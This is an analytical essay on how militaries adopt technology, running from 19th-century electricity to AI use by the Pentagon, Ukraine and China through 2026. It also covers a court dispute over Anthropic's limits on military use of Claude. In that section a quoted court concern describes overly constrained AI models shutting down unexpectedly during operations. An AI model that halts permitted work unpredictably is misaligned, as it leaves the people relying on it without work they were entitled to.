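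In the late 19th century, many people expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons such as destructive rays. Militaries instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. Electrification did not take off in American industry until the 1920s, about four decades after the major inventions, and radar became important only in the 1940s. Militaries also had to compete with companies for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the U.S. Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

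To test their theory, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, whose electrical industry was much weaker. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse code machines. The Germans could read detailed Russian messages and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men.

General backwardness or a rigid military could also explain this failure, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few uses and need a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15 in total. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia's weak electrical industry, rather than its general economic or organizational problems, held back its use of electricity.

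The comparison supports their argument but does not rule out Horowitz's, since industry and organization can both be bottlenecks. Their most striking evidence on electricity concerns the Russian army, while the submarines belonged to the navy, which may have been better at adopting new technology. One of their American examples fits Horowitz's theory well. The U.S. Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

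Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have its largest effects in areas such as communications, logistics, intelligence and decision support, rather than in weapons. They expect militaries with access to many AI engineers to do better than those that rely on a few star researchers. In Horowitz's civilian scenario, a middle power with good access to commercial AI can start to catch up with the United States. Ding and Dafoe predict that such a country will struggle to catch up without a broad base of skills and industry.

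They also expect change to take longer. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. This date is the least certain part of their forecast because it assumes that AI will spread through militaries at the same pace as one earlier technology.

### Can rivals copy complex weapons?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the main critics of Horowitz's work on suicide bombing, argue that modern weapons have become much harder to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they say that a country needs specialized laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers before it can use a rival's designs. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. Even the United States needed ten years and more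 than $90 million to reproduce a material from its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

The Gillis compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany caught up in three to five years. China started work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and its hackers obtained about 50 terabytes of American data, including stealth aircraft designs. China also spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, but the Gillis judged it still inferior to the F-22.

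Andrea and Mauro Gilli expect AI to follow the same pattern, with countries needing to invest heavily in many disciplines and learn through trial and error before they can integrate AI into weapons. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Andrea Gilli added that the American defense industry would not soon lose its advantage because of digital technology and dual-use components. This contradicts Horowitz's civilian scenario, in which commercial technology helps other countries catch up.

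The Gillis largely agree with the military-only scenario, which Horowitz set out citing a forthcoming version of their work. But in explaining slow adoption, Horowitz emphasizes militaries that have a technology but cannot reorganize to use it well, while the Gillis emphasize countries that cannot build a competitive weapon. The Gillis' explanation would gain support if a flexible military stole designs but still could not produce a working system, and Horowitz's would if a military had the working system but used it badly.

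How far the Gillis' argument applies to AI depends partly on whether stealth aircraft are typical. They treat the J-20 as an example of a general trend, while Horowitz considers stealth unusually difficult to copy. A copied AI model can also work as well as the original on suitable computers, whereas a stolen aircraft blueprint leaves out much of the know-how needed to build the plane. The Gillis' argument is therefore stronger for integrating AI with aircraft, sensors and communications than for the model itself.

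## How has the AI forecast fared by late 2026?

By late 2026, militaries had gained access to commercial AI about as quickly as Horowitz's civilian scenario implied, but few had shown that they could fight better with it. The United States gave AI tools to more than a million staff within months and used a commercial model to help choose targets in its war with Iran. Yet it was slow to obtain even a few thousand cheap drones. Ukraine, with far less money, built millions of drones and reorganized its forces to use them.

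### The cost of access

In 2018 Horowitz could not say whether militaries would have to train their own AI or could obtain finished models. It is now fairly clear that they can obtain finished general-purpose language models. Few defense ministries could afford to train a leading model, but companies train them for civilian customers and sell access. In 2025 Google and several other American companies agreed to supply AI tools across the federal government at steep discounts, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more of their tools on classified networks.

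Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish models that anyone can download, which spares a military the cost of training one.

The U.S. military has also used commercial AI in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that grew out of the drone-video program Horowitz discussed in 2018. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that AI tools helped combine intelligence and assemble packages of strikes, and that militaries have also used AI in operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

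Horowitz had suggested that systems for managing battles might have no close civilian equivalent. The Maven platform puts a general-purpose commercial model inside specialized military software. A rival could obtain a comparable model much more easily than the intelligence feeds, secure networks and trained staff around it. The evidence therefore favors the civilian scenario for models but doesn't settle the question for complete systems. It also doesn't show that gaps between militaries are narrowing, since the clearest example of commercial AI in a large air campaign comes from the country that was already ahead.

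### Adoption inside the Pentagon

In August 2025, Radha Iyengar Plumb and Horowitz argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the Pentagon was stuck in experimentation, running impressive trials that never spread to the wider force. Officials had just moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office out of the senior leadership and into the research and engineering department. Plumb and Horowitz feared the move would mark AI as a research project and expose it to slow budgeting and administration. Plumb used to run the office, so she had reason to defend its standing.

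The number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The June figure is about 43 percent of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million. But Fortune (2026) cautions that nobody has established whether the resulting work is any good.

Many of these uses are also easy to adopt. Service members have used generative AI to write personnel evaluations and award citations, which saves time without threatening anyone's career. Horowitz would call these sustaining innovations and expect them to spread quickly even through a rigid organization.

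Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program that helps headquarters process and act on large amounts of data, is a better test because it resembles the battle-management systems that Horowitz expected to require more change. Plumb and Horowitz say that it produced a first usable version in 18 months and reached global deployment six months later. They credit its success to changing working procedures along with the software, and to having operators work directly with engineers and senior leaders. This supports Horowitz's emphasis on organization, but also suggests that a large military can make some of the necessary changes within two years. The program did not require the services to give up favored weapons or change who reaches senior command, changes that Horowitz expected to meet more resistance.

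The Iran campaign fits his forecast less well. Kane and Chaudhry put its initial tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If AI made this possible within existing commands, a military can gain a great deal without much upheaval. But the comparison does not isolate AI's effect, because sensors, weapons and networks also improved over those 23 years. A count of targets also does not show whether they were the right ones.

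A lack of official ambition is no longer the main obstacle to the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department issued an AI strategy in January 2026 and wants an "AI-first" force. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes a rush of memorandums, new tools and more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of the year, but argues that the department neglected hiring. Horowitz similarly argued in 2018 that militaries need to recruit and promote people who understand the technology.

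American strategists disagree about how much else the military must change to use AI. Some want new formations and doctrine designed around it, while others favor gradual improvements to intelligence, logistics and administration. An essay in War on the Rocks calls this a false choice. Horowitz's approach supports that view, because the right amount of reorganization depends on what the AI is used for.

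### The comparison with China

Plumb and Horowitz warn that Chinese adoption of AI is accelerating and that the real race between the United States and China is over adoption. They expect China to subsidize its AI companies, steal intellectual property and exploit American technology, but they do not measure how far the Chinese military has adopted AI.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) compares the procurement systems of the United States and its rivals, using Chinese-language doctrine and data on Russian strikes with the Lancet, a drone that loiters before diving on its target. Ruzic argues that the American gap is institutional rather than technological, because American procurement rewards compliance with rules while shortages push rivals toward choices that make their weapons more lethal. On this account, less money can help a military adapt, whereas in Horowitz's theory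 more money makes adoption easier.

The evidence on Russia in this comparison comes from combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no comparable record. Chinese doctrine shows how officers intend to use AI, but not whether their units can do it.

Horowitz's age measure does not settle whether the U.S. or Chinese military is more flexible. Dating China's military from the 1949 revolution makes it older than the U.S. military if the American defeat in Vietnam counts as a lost major war, but far younger if it does not. Both countries have strong AI companies, so organization should be decisive under the theory, but its measures do not clearly show which military has the organizational advantage.

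### Ukraine and "precise mass"

Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for cheap, accurate weapons that a military can use in large numbers. Militaries once had to choose between many crude weapons and a few sophisticated ones. In a December 2024 essay in War on the Rocks, Horowitz and a coauthor argue that technology has reduced the need to choose and made precision strikes possible for weak actors. The Houthis in Yemen, for example, have attacked Red Sea shipping with Iranian Shahed-136 drones and with derivatives they build themselves.

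Ukraine has taken the idea furthest. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The armed forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) attributes 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone to drones. The Hornet, a model Ukraine gets from the United States, costs less than $10,000 to produce.

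Drone production is a poor measure of AI adoption because it overstates AI's role. AI is mainly useful for coping with jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. With Ukraine's TFL-1 system, a human chooses the target, and the drone can finish the attack alone if the link fails. Ukrainian forces also solve this problem without AI, by guiding drones through fiber-optic cables that cannot be jammed.

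The war in Ukraine is a better measure of organizational change. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. Soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and government agencies work together closely enough that a new product can go from prototype to the front within weeks. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu describes how drones, combat data and human command have been combined into a single process for finding and striking targets. The industrial obstacles that Andrea and Mauro Gilli identified in their work on drone warfare matter less for small drones, which scattered workshops can build.

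The United States has moved much more slowly. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 systems through its "drone dominance" program, and suppliers had shipped fewer than 3,000. Ukraine could produce the whole order in about two days at its 2025 rate. This fits Horowitz's old worry that a military built around expensive aircraft would hesitate over cheap drones. But Ukraine was fighting for survival and the United States was not, so the gap may be due to motive as much as organization. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) treat urgency, speed and scale as the three themes of their study of Ukraine's drone effort.

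The war also complicates the idea that adoption is a threshold a military either crosses or does not. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) describes both sides as constantly innovating and adapting to try to gain an edge. Horowitz and colleagues likewise attribute Ukraine's recent gains to fielding new systems faster than Russia can counter them. Each advantage may be brief, as the civilian scenario predicts, but an organization that keeps producing new ones can stay ahead for longer.

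### Have drones changed war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara et al. (2022) argued that drones are vulnerable, that they need costly equipment and trained operators, and that enemies can thwart them by hiding. Much of this has held up. Ukrainian troops now advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees because Russian drones have trouble seeing them in those conditions. The point about cost is less persuasive for drones that sell for a small fraction of the price of a missile or an aircraft.

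A December 2025 article in *War Room*, a publication of the U.S. Army War College, accepts that drones add new tactical capabilities but argues that they have not influenced strategic outcomes. In February 2026, Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to its expanded drone operations. The area was small compared with what Russia still held, and they concede that the gains may not make a settlement more likely. However, *Precise Mass in Action*, a *RUSI Journal* study of Ukraine's long-range attack drones, concludes that such drones can have a strategic impact on the defender.

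Drones have not decided the war in Ukraine, as the skeptics say, but Horowitz's definition of a major military innovation does not require that. Drones cause most frontline casualties and force armies to move under cover, which comes close to meeting the definition. Ukraine is therefore a plausible demonstration point for precise mass, though not yet for AI.

Ukraine's drone industry also depends on suppliers it cannot control. Nearly all its drones contained Chinese components in the first year of the war, but Ukraine had cut that share to about 38 percent by 2025. Horowitz and colleagues list Starlink, the American satellite internet service, among the providers whose support is uncertain.

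### When the supplier objects

The Pentagon had a different supplier problem with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted the most capable AI without such limits (CNAS, 2026). In March 2026, after months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

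He did so under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail.

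On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

Horowitz's two conditions, enough money and a flexible organization, do not cover the supplier's consent. A military can meet both and still lack that consent. The companies that develop commercial AI have other customers, legal concerns and principles of their own.

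How much this limits a military depends on its alternatives. The United States could turn to several other leading companies, and its use of commercial AI kept growing during the dispute. A country without such companies would be in a weaker position, because a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, could cut it off. It could use downloadable models instead, since their makers cannot easily withdraw a copy that a military runs on its own computers. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies may respond by accepting military terms or by avoiding military work.

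### How Horowitz's own view has developed

Horowitz's recent work gives more attention to how militaries use AI after they acquire it. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries are adopting AI faster than governments can agree on rules for it. At a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, 35 countries endorsed the resulting document, down from about 60 at each of the two previous summits. Neither the United States nor China signed. Horowitz and Kahn worry that militaries will deploy AI under improvised policies and with little chance to learn from one another, and they urge middle powers to take the lead.

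Their article describes rapid diffusion but does not mention adoption capacity theory or use its two requirements. It treats adoption as a range, from experiments to full deployment. This is closer to the sliding scale the Yale reviewer wanted than to Horowitz's original coding of success and failure.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, examines how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. He proposes that users' trust in a technology passes through three stages:

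- At first, people trust it too much. They fall into automation bias, which means accepting a machine's judgment when they should question it.
- After accidents or disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Horowitz compares this "trust gap" to the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones.
- With experience, their expectations come to match what the technology can do.

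The danger in the first stage is that an officer might believe a false warning of a missile attack. In the second, an officer might instead ignore a reliable system that could have shown that the warning was false. Horowitz presents the stages as a conceptual model and says there is too little evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability.

The article cites the 2010 book and the 2018 forecast to support the claim that the winners from new technology are usually those who develop the strategy and doctrine to exploit it. It shares the theory's emphasis on organizations but does not use the theory's concepts of financial intensity or organizational capital to predict who will adopt AI.

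It also differs from the earlier work in two ways. The original theory treats successful adoption as a source of power, but here a military can make itself less safe by adopting AI too eagerly. Motive also matters much more. Horowitz expects states to take greater risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. This brings his view closer to those of the Gillis and his other critics.

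Horowitz and Kahn found in an earlier study that people with little knowledge and experience of AI are especially prone to overconfidence in it. Most of the Pentagon's 1.5 million AI users started within a six-month period, so without good training many of them may still trust the tools too much.
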